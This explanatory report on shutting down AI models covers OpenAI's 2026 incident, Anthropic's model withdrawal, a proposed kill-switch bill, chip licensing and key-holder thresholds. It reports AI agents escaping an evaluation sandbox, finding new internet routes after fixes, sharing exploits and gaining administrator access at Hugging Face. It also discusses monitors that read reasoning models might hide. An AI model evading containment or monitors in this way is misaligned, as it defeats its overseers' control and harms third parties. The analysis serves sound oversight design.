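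Each machine could send back a signed confirmation when it halts its copy of the model, and an attestation could show what software the machine is running afterwards. The lab could then verify that every listed copy has stopped by comparing the confirmations with its list of running copies. This check would miss a copy that isn't on the list, because the lab wouldn't notice that its confirmation was absent.

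OpenAI had this problem twice. By July 23 it had reports that all workloads involving the model family were shut down, yet two days later it stopped training and inference of the main model and its derivatives. Either the earlier reports were incomplete or they covered fewer kinds of work. On July 29 it found one more checkpoint, which it described as low-traffic. Responders who look for activity can easily miss a copy that handles few requests, but that copy can start working again whenever someone sends it a task.

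Derivative models make the list harder to keep. A new model trained from an old one's weights may inherit the behavior that made the lab stop the old one. To find all the derivatives, the lab needs a record of which checkpoint came from which.

The delays therefore came from deciding to stop the runs and from finding every copy. OpenAI took 22 days after the June 27 alert to begin stopping runs permanently, and another ten to find the last copy it has reported. No public evidence shows that anyone was waiting for a signature, or that a machine kept running because it couldn't verify an order. OpenAI might not publish such a detail, but a perfect signature scheme would not have shortened the delays it does describe.

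Keys could still help with the inventory. If every machine has to request a key before it can load the weights, the key service's log lists the machines that have loaded the model. With such a log, responders might have found the low-traffic checkpoint sooner in July. The log would have to go back to when the oldest running copy was loaded, and it would miss any copy that a machine decrypted and then passed to another.

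### Keeping a stopped model stopped

OpenAI blocked restarts on July 20 by changing its software so that ExploitGym would fail whenever anyone tried to run it, and by removing ExploitGym from the index of evaluations. An administrator could presumably reverse both changes. OpenAI also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations in the research environment, and began rekeying the checkpoints (protecting them with new keys).

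Withholding keys has its most direct effect here, because it blocks new loads. The benefit of rekeying depends on what OpenAI meant by the term, which it has not specified. If it replaced only the master keys, anyone who already had a data key could still open the files. Removing the old copies was therefore at least as important as changing the keys.

Before the first restart in July, OpenAI removed a shared password from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory that it knew about and restricted the requests agents could make. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by just after midnight UTC on July 8 agents had found another route to the internet. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws without understanding that the agents were looking for others and sharing what they learned.

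OpenAI was more cautious the second time, reviewing research workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A key can prevent a restart until enough people approve it, but those people still have to judge whether the problem is fixed.

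### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's monitoring system should notify security and research teams within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as one about a breach of a critical security boundary, page the teams at any hour. OpenAI now expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

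On June 27 the responders had a genuine alert and asked whether it was serious enough to justify a stop. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run for any genuine alert that OpenAI classed as severe. In August the company was still working out which behaviors should trigger which response.

The two periods together allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. At Hugging Face, the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from running code in one component to administrator-level access across several clusters. A pause within an hour would have come soon enough to interrupt that attack, though perhaps not a faster one.

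The rule also depends on the monitors. OpenAI requires them for any training or evaluation that involves tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that took part in the incident. For Astra, a newer model with stronger hacking abilities, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. Small detectors check every token (a fragment of text) the model produces and pass possible problems to slower AI systems that investigate more thoroughly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference.

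Some of these investigators read the model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. The monitors also examine what the models do, which is harder to disguise.

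In August OpenAI was also building a system to terminate evaluations if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. This would remove a common cause of blocked stops, since a stop would no longer depend on somebody being awake.

A program that stops models automatically needs a key or credential that works without human approval. Anyone who stole it could shut down evaluations at will, and so could anyone who learned what sets off the alarm. Giving the program only the stop key would limit the damage to wrongful stops. These would waste time and money, which is acceptable for a research evaluation but more serious for a service that hospitals or banks depend on. The program also will not stop a model if the monitors miss the problem.

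For Astra's customers, OpenAI has automated a much smaller kind of stop, in which a similar monitor halts individual tasks that look unauthorized while the model keeps serving everyone else. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API ends. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These mistakes do little enough harm that nobody needs to approve each stop.

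### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in an evening

A month before OpenAI's incident, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users within hours because the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, its general-use version, had been on the market for three days. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon gave officials a report on how it had got around safeguards on the technology, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned around 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

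Both models were still available when that deadline passed. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It announced on its status page at 8:50 pm that it had suspended access, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud business announced at 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to Pingoru's copy of the notice, *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm. The withdrawal took three and a half to five hours from the written order, after roughly a day of argument about whether it was necessary.

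Amazon's notice confirms that a lab may have to ask a cloud company to cut off some of its customers. A lab that depends on such requests should agree on the procedure with the cloud company beforehand, including how the company will check that requests are genuine. Otherwise, someone impersonating the lab could take its models offline.

Anthropic also cut off more users than the government had asked it to. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the directive to the Commerce Department. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, but Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality in an evening. A lab can cut off one group of users only if it already knows which users belong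 to that group.

This withdrawal was much faster than OpenAI's shutdown in July, probably because customers reach a released model through a few interfaces that the lab and its cloud partners know about, whereas researchers can leave checkpoints and experiments in many places. Anthropic and Amazon also described removing access, which is easier than halting a model. A lab can reject every request while copies of the model remain loaded in memory, and an agent already working may not need a new request to continue. The June case is therefore good evidence of how fast a lab can cut off customers, but weak evidence of how fast it could stop a model acting on its own.

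A company has good reason not to withdraw a product because of a phone call, since anyone can phone. A digital signature on the export controls directive to Anthropic could have proved who sent it, but not whether the order was lawful or justified. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and it considered the reported weakness minor and also present in other companies' models. It complied but objected, arguing that the power to block unsafe models should come from a transparent process set out in law.

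The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW, and Anthropic said that Fable would return worldwide the next day.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would set out when the government can order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, so the incident can't have inspired the text. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter argued that no current law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

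Within 90 days of becoming law, the bill would have the Department of Homeland Security issue rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut down the system

The list does not mention training, which OpenAI had to stop in July. "Shut down" may cover stopping a training run, but the bill does not define the term. The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or switching the operations that depend on it to an older version, and weigh the risk that a stop would disrupt critical infrastructure.

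The emergency power applies once the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control over a system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown.

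A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during a dispute, so a mistaken order could keep a widely used service offline for days.

#### Preserving weights and proving compliance

A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the records of what the system did. Destroying the only decryption key would violate this duty, because nobody could then open the encrypted files. Custodians would need to hold at least one usable copy of the key after the shutdown. The duty begins with the order, so it would not prevent a company from destroying a key earlier.

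The company would also have to notify the system's users as far as practicable and confirm to the department that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Outside verification would help because a company can miss copies of its own models, as OpenAI did when it found another checkpoint six days after the July 23 reports. But inspectors would also have to find every copy, and they would know less than the company about where its researchers keep their files.

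The bill leaves custody to the companies and the department's later rules. It does not mention cryptographic keys, specify how many people inside a company must agree to a stop, or set a time limit in hours for carrying out an order.

Most violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. A minor violation of the emergency provisions would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days. A company at the bill's revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so defying an order would cost it far more than obeying. The largest labs could absorb the fine more easily.

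#### Incidents the bill might miss

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop. The company must also offer the system to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a new model, which has no revenue from the year before. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

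July's break-in might also fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "structured testing", while the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming, a form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. It could add that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part in the intrusion. A court might accept either reading, so the sponsors would do better to state that an incident counts once a model under test affects anyone outside the test.

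The reporting deadline is also long for an emergency power. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, whereas the agents compromised Hugging Face in three days. The department could act sooner if it heard from a victim or another company, as the government did from Amazon in June.

#### The bill's prospects

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so his influence is growing. In September the Senate blocked an attempt by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to speed up a bill on emergency shutdown of advanced AI, as Mark reported on an investment blog in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026).

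Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Before the midterm elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) suggests that Trump may have to reconsider, especially on AI, where both parties support some regulation.

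## Permission to run that expires unless renewed

A stop order has to reach every machine, and OpenAI's search for the last running checkpoint in July 2026 showed how easily a lab can miss one. An expiring license instead lets a machine run only while it holds a recent signed permission, so the machine stops if nobody renews the permission. This is a dead man's switch, named after the handle that brakes a train when the driver lets go.

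Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the basic reason for making a chip stop when its permission isn't renewed: nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. An owner who wants to keep running can also block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore consider expiry the only reliable way to build a remote off switch.

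Unlike withholding a decryption key, withholding a license also stops a model that is already running, because the machine has to keep checking its license.

Researchers proposed most of these licenses to help governments control smuggled or stolen chips. A lab could use the same idea on its own cluster without new chips, by running a program that shuts a model down unless it receives a fresh license. But anyone with administrator access could remove the program, and OpenAI's agents gained such access in July. The published proposals put the check in the chip, where it is much harder to remove.

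### From request to expiry

The simplest design is offline licensing, so called because the chip needs no permanent connection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that works as follows:

1. The owner sends a regulator the chip's unique ID.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing that ID, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works.
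3. The chip checks the signature and the ID, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The ID prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the serial number prevents reuse. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week.

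But an allowance of cycles has no end date. An owner can save a chip's allowance by leaving it idle, or collect spare licenses, and keep running the chip after the regulator stops issuing licenses. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for an attestation that the chip has used its old ones. For emergencies, a license that expires at a fixed time would be better, because the lab would know when the last machine must stop. The chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back.

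### Four places to put the check

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the idea to policymakers under the name "operating licenses". A security module on each data center AI chip would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie's 2024 design puts the check in the firmware of existing chips, which would be quicker to implement.

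Petrie's 2025 design spreads the license check across the chip. Thousands of small circuits each control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and each needs its own license. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would occupy roughly 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

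Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious of the four. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee processor" that inspects everything going in or out. It could enforce detailed rules, such as requiring a license only for training runs above a certain size. The other three designs turn the whole chip on or off, whatever model it is running.

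| Design | What checks the license | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware license | The chip's existing firmware | About 6 months to develop, a year to deploy | Physical attacks on the chip |
| CNAS's operating license | A security module on the chip | 18 months to 4 years | Today's modules aren't designed for well-funded attackers who have the chip in hand |
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | Thousands of circuits across the chip | At least one new generation of chips | Nobody can change the built-in public key |
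| FlexHEG | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | 1 to 4 years to build into leading chips | An attacker has only one processor to defeat |

### How several states would change the rules

A flexHEG's rules are part of its firmware, so whoever can approve new firmware controls the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that the device count valid signatures and install an update only if k of n parties have signed it. A license could specify the oldest version of the rules that a chip may use, so an owner who refused to update would eventually be unable to use the chip.

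In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how this might work between rival powers. In their basic arrangement, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a limited time, such as three months, unless a majority extends it.

With five states as approvers, a new rule would need all five signatures, and an extension would need three. If one state vetoed a new rule, the other four could keep the old one in force. If three states refused to sign anything, every device would lock when its rules expired, or allow only a restricted set of uses.

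The extension prevents one state from threatening to shut down everyone's chips, but the number of signatures it should require is hard to choose. If a single approver could extend the old rules, a state could publicly agree to a stricter version and secretly keep its own data centers on the old one. With three approvers and a majority rule, two of them could refuse extensions until the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest that approvers keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature, so nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

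Another option considered was to let a large majority of states change the rules. Under a 4-of-5 rule, though, four states could slow down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. Major powers would probably insist on a veto, so the state most tolerant of risk would decide how strict the rules could be.

### What chips can already do

Public documents suggest that the H100 has most of what Petrie's firmware license needs. It accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and blocks a return to older versions. It isn't clear whether it has enough protected memory to record used licenses. The H100 also has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them.

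In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and placed enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. Ansari classed tamper-resistant metering, which a license based on computation depends on, as plausible but without a working prototype. In 2024, Petrie hoped that chip makers could deploy firmware licenses within a year, but no AI chip maker has announced one since.

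Location checks are closer to use. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (December 1, 2026) reported that NVIDIA would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also send inspectors.

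Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic on-site audits alone could satisfy this requirement. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but NVIDIA privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

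Knowing where a chip is doesn't stop it from running, but a chip that can prove its identity to a distant server has one of the parts that licensing needs. Licensing would also need the license check itself, a meter or clock that the owner can't falsify, much better physical protection, and an authority to sign the licenses.

### A 24-hour license

Suppose a lab's licenses last 24 hours and each machine renews its license every six hours. At any moment, a machine has between 18 and 24 hours left on its license. If the lab refuses all renewals from noon on Monday, the first machines stop at 6 am on Tuesday and the last at noon.

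If the signing service breaks down at noon on Monday instead, the machines stop at the same times, because they receive no new licenses in either case. The lab's engineers have 18 hours to repair the service before legitimate work begins to halt.

| License length | Machine asks for renewal | Longest delay after a refusal | Outage that every machine survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Every 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
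| 24 hours | Only at expiry | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 days | Every day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | Every week | 90 days | 83 days |

If machines request renewal more often, engineers have more time to repair the signing service during an outage, and a shutdown takes no longer. But the longest outage that every machine can run through is always shorter than the longest time a machine can keep running after a refusal. A lab that wants its machines to stop within an hour therefore has to keep its signing service from ever failing for an hour.

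Petrie (2025) favors licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. That duration seems sensible for catching smuggled chips but far too long for stopping a model that is attacking somebody. Even a 24-hour license could have expired too late to interrupt OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

Short licenses also require many signatures. A cluster of 100,000 chips with hourly renewals needs 2.4 million licenses a day. People can't approve that many, so a program has to sign them. An intruder who took over that program could keep renewing the licenses of a model that the key holders wanted to stop. Isolated clusters also need a way to receive licenses. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, so that licenses can come in but weights can't leave.

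A longer license does not help after a power cut. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so a data center that lost power while the signing service was down could not restart. The 2024 design lets a chip store spare licenses, though the chip loses whatever remained of the license in use.

A lab would therefore do better to use expiry to back up stop orders than to replace them. A stop order halts most copies within minutes, and expiry later stops the machines that the order missed. Expiry only works if the lab stops renewing the licenses for those machines. If a forgotten checkpoint shares a chip with approved work, a license for the whole chip lets both keep running.

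### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 blog post by David Reber Jr., calls hardware kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Reber argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that the owner can't remove, like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users distrust the systems it was meant to protect.

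NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to publish the post. It released the post in English and Chinese a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Part of Reber's objection doesn't apply to these proposals. Reber attacks controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", whereas an operating license would be public, and the buyer would know about it before paying. CNAS had already argued in December 2024 that built-in controls can be good or bad, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave as a good example. This module in iPhones and MacBooks accepts only legitimate operating systems, which helps deter theft. NVIDIA itself restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. Petrie thinks a basic license would be simpler to build than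 that restriction, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of work it was doing.

The argument about a single point of failure is much stronger. NVIDIA's firmware key is already one, since chips trust any update signed with it. But an owner can decline a suspicious update and keep working, while an owner who depends on licenses needs the signing authority to continue.

### The signing key as a target

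Someone who stole the licensing key could defeat the off switch by issuing unlimited licenses. Destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie recommends HSMs, encrypted backups in several places, requiring a quorum of independent parties to use the key, and separate keys for different batches of chips. Each backup is also another copy that someone could steal.

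A further problem with Petrie's 2025 design is that no one can replace the public key. The manufacturer builds it into the chip's circuits, which also prevents tampering. If a thief copied the private key, the owners of that batch of chips could not switch to a new one. The main version uses ECDSA. In case someone breaks that algorithm, Petrie proposed adding circuits that use other algorithms, and some that compare stored secrets without any cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced make that variety look essential.

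### Coercion by governments

An authority that can refuse a license can do so for bad reasons. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, and if it also controlled the licenses, it could disable chips in other countries during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers would have good reason to prefer chips without this control, even if those chips performed worse.

Petrie and colleagues concede that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose either requiring several major states to approve every rule or using flexHEGs only to verify what chips are doing, which would give governments no new power to switch chips off. Joint approval protects the states that hold a veto much better than it protects anyone else. A state that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could also refuse to renew permission for everyone else's chips.

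### Chips already sold

Building flexHEGs into new chips doesn't affect old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if it started now. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies are building this decade, but the built-in version will almost certainly miss that date.

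A firmware update could cover some existing chips sooner. Governments could require it by law or as a condition for buying more chips, and manufacturers could make their warranties depend on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that attackers with enough resources may be able to tamper with firmware licenses. Smugglers would also have reason to avoid the update, though honest companies would probably install it. This matters less for a lab that wants to stop its own models, since it can choose which chips it uses.

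### Services that depend on the model

A refused license could also halt a hospital's software or a bank's fraud checks. Several proposals would soften the effect. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip whose license has expired can keep running at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes limiting how the chip uses its memory, which slows AI work but has little effect on the rest of the system. Slowing the chips may be enough to interrupt a large training run, but a slowed model can still do harm, especially if it already has the passwords it needs.

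Petrie and colleagues would instead permanently guarantee some uses. A flexHEG without a current license could still do small-scale computing or run specific models that the authorities had signed as safe. A hospital could then rely on its approved model even if the signing service failed or a government turned hostile. But nobody could withdraw the guarantee or reliably fix a flaw in it. If an approved model later proved dangerous, refusing to renew a flexHEG's license would not stop it from running that model.

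## How many people to stop a model and how many to restart it

Whether a lab stops a model by ordering it to shut down or by refusing to renew its license, it has to decide how many key holders must agree. Under a t-of-n rule, t corrupt holders can carry out an illegitimate action. A legitimate action fails if n − t + 1 holders are absent or unwilling, because only t − 1 are left to sign. With a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three holders either to carry out an illegitimate action or to block a legitimate one. Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 increases the first number to four but reduces the second to two.

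### Five independent key holders

Suppose a lab has five key holders. In an emergency, each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, which here includes having had their key stolen, and a 10% chance of being unreachable. Suppose also that one holder's trouble makes trouble for the others no more likely. If p is the chance that a holder is corrupt, the chance of abuse is the sum of

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

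for every i from t to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a 3-of-5 rule this gives

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

or about 0.008%. The chance of blocking comes from the same formula, with 10% in place of 2% and the sum starting at n − t + 1.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are corrupt | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
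| 1-of-5 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 41% |

The 2% and 10% are invented, and no lab has published real figures. But for any small probabilities, each extra required signature makes abuse far less likely and blocking far more likely. Requiring everyone's signature is nearly always a mistake for an emergency power.

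A corrupt holder can also refuse to sign a legitimate order, which the table ignores. If a lab wants to withstand c corrupt holders and a further a absent ones, it needs t to be at least c + 1, so that the corrupt ones can't act alone. It also needs n − t to be at least c + a, so that the others can act without them. Adding the two conditions gives

n ≥ 2c + a + 1

A lab needs a 2-of-5 rule to withstand one corrupt key holder and two absent ones, and a 3-of-6 rule to withstand two corrupt holders and one absent one.

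### One cause that affects all five

Key holders at the same company are rarely independent. They may use the same login service, carry the same model of phone and report to the same boss. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single cause, such as an intruder taking over the system that manages their devices, compromises all five holders at once. Suppose there is a separate 1% chance that a single cause, such as a network failure, makes all five unreachable.

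| Rule | Abuse, with a shared cause | Blocking, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| 2-of-5 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3-of-5 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 4-of-5 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 1.0% | 42% |

Under the 3-of-5 rule, abuse is now about 130 times as likely as before. Raising the threshold from three to five no longer noticeably reduces the risk of abuse, but it still increases the risk of blocking to 42%. A lab in this position would gain much more by halving the chance of the shared cause than by requiring more signatures.

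### A lower threshold for stopping

Because stop and restart orders use separate keys, a lab can require only a few keyholders to stop a model and more to restart it. A mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a failure to stop, and a stop often can't wait until morning the way a restart can.

Under a 2-of-5 rule for stopping and a 4-of-5 rule for restarting, the first table gives a 0.046% chance that too few holders are available to stop the model and a 0.00008% chance that corrupt holders can restart it. A legitimate restart would fail at the first attempt about 8% of the time, but a holder who is asleep or on a plane will probably answer within a day.

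This combination also lets any two holders stop the model and keep it stopped, because only three others remain and a restart needs four. When the minimum number of holders orders a stop, the others can overrule them only if the two thresholds add up to n or less. With 2-of-5 for stopping and 3-of-5 for restarting, the remaining three can restart the model even if the two were right to stop it and the three simply dislike losing money. A minority veto seems safer for a model that has attacked somebody, but overruling the two is easier to defend for an ordinary product that hospitals and businesses rely on.

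If two keys are enough to stop a model, the stop is easy to misuse. A disgruntled employee with one accomplice could interrupt an expensive training run. Criminals who stole two keys could demand payment not to use them, and a rival could bribe two holders to take a service offline on the day of its own launch. Even without a crime, a team that wants another team's accelerators has a motive to judge that team's model unsafe. If wrongful stops happen often, managers will also press for a higher threshold, which may make it harder for the lab to stop a model when it needs to.

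### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear states have faced this trade-off for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never problem, because a nuclear weapon should always work when the legitimate authority orders its use (no blocking) and never work otherwise (no abuse).

The American two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. Two officers staff each Minuteman missile launch center and must act together. According to Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, five crews control a squadron of missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them. One rogue crew can't launch alone, but to prevent a launch, four of the five would have to refuse. This 2-of-5 rule makes a launch harder to block than a 3-of-5 rule would, which was evidently a priority for its designers.

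These rules restrain the people who carry out a launch order, but an American president can decide on a launch alone. The crews are supposed to obey any valid order, so a single order leads all of them to act. This is intended in a missile force, but in a lab it would defeat the purpose of having several key holders, because at least some of them must be free to refuse the chief executive.

The United States also uses coded locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code that its crew doesn't normally have. It began fitting them to weapons in Europe in the 1960s. Commanders worried that the codes might not reach them in a war. Blair wrote that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using such a code. If Blair was right, people who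 feared that the locks would block a launch disabled a protection against abuse without telling those who had asked for it. Engineers at a lab could likewise disable an approval requirement without telling anyone if it kept delaying their work.

The nuclear rules are a better guide to restart keys than to stop keys. Launching a missile resembles restarting a dangerous model or reading its weights, because doing nothing is normally the safe choice and more approvals are worth some delay. Delaying a stop order, however, is dangerous.

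### Emergency pauses on blockchains

Financial services that run on blockchains (shared records that many computers maintain) offer a closer parallel to stop orders. Their programs move money automatically, and a flaw can cost users millions of dollars within minutes, so many services give a small group the power to pause the programs.

Gearbox, a lending service, has the clearest difference in thresholds, with a 1-of-n stop and a t-of-n restart. Its *Pausable/Unpausable admin* assigns pausing and unpausing to separate roles. An ordinary account with a single key may hold the pausing role, so that its owner can react quickly, but the unpausing role "should be a multisig" (a multisignature account).

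Lido, which manages users' cryptocurrency deposits, limits what its emergency committee can do instead of relying only on a high threshold. Its members govern by voting, which can take days, so a faster way to pause is useful. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee in which three of six signers could pause withdrawals. Lido's *GateSeal* calls it "utterly reckless" to let a committee pause and resume withdrawals without safeguards. The committee could therefore pause withdrawals only once, before an expiry date, and for no more than 14 days. A corrupt committee could at most delay withdrawals for those two weeks, or for less time if the members voted to resume sooner.

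Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the successor system, which keeps most of these limits. A committee can pause only the programs assigned to it and can't resume any of them. After pausing a program, it loses its power over that program until Lido's members vote to restore it. Lido initially set each pause to 21 days, based on how long its members might take to decide: about ten days for two consecutive votes, at least four days of mandatory delay and seven days for analysis. A committee also loses the power to pause if it doesn't signal at least once a year that it can still respond. This removes unresponsive committees automatically, but a committee that merely forgets the deadline will be unable to act in an emergency.

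A lab could copy some of these limits more easily than others. Denying the stop group any power to restart seems right for nearly every model. Letting the group use its stop power only once is riskier. OpenAI widened its shutdown several times in July 2026, and under that limit, holders who had stopped the evaluation runs could not have stopped the rest of the model family. A lab could let the same holders extend a stop but not start an unrelated one.

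The automatic end of a pause would be worse for a dangerous model, because anyone who could delay the larger group's decision for three weeks would get the model running again. Lido recognized a version of this problem and added a way to extend a pause while its members deliberate. If a model may be dangerous, a lab should set no time limit on the pause, so that the model stays off until enough people approve a restart.

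### The Balancer pools that nobody could pause

Balancer is an exchange on which customers trade against pools of other users' money. In its original design, the power to pause the exchange expired after three months, when the system "becomes unstoppable", according to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*. This was attractive because nobody, including the company, would have lasting power to freeze trading.

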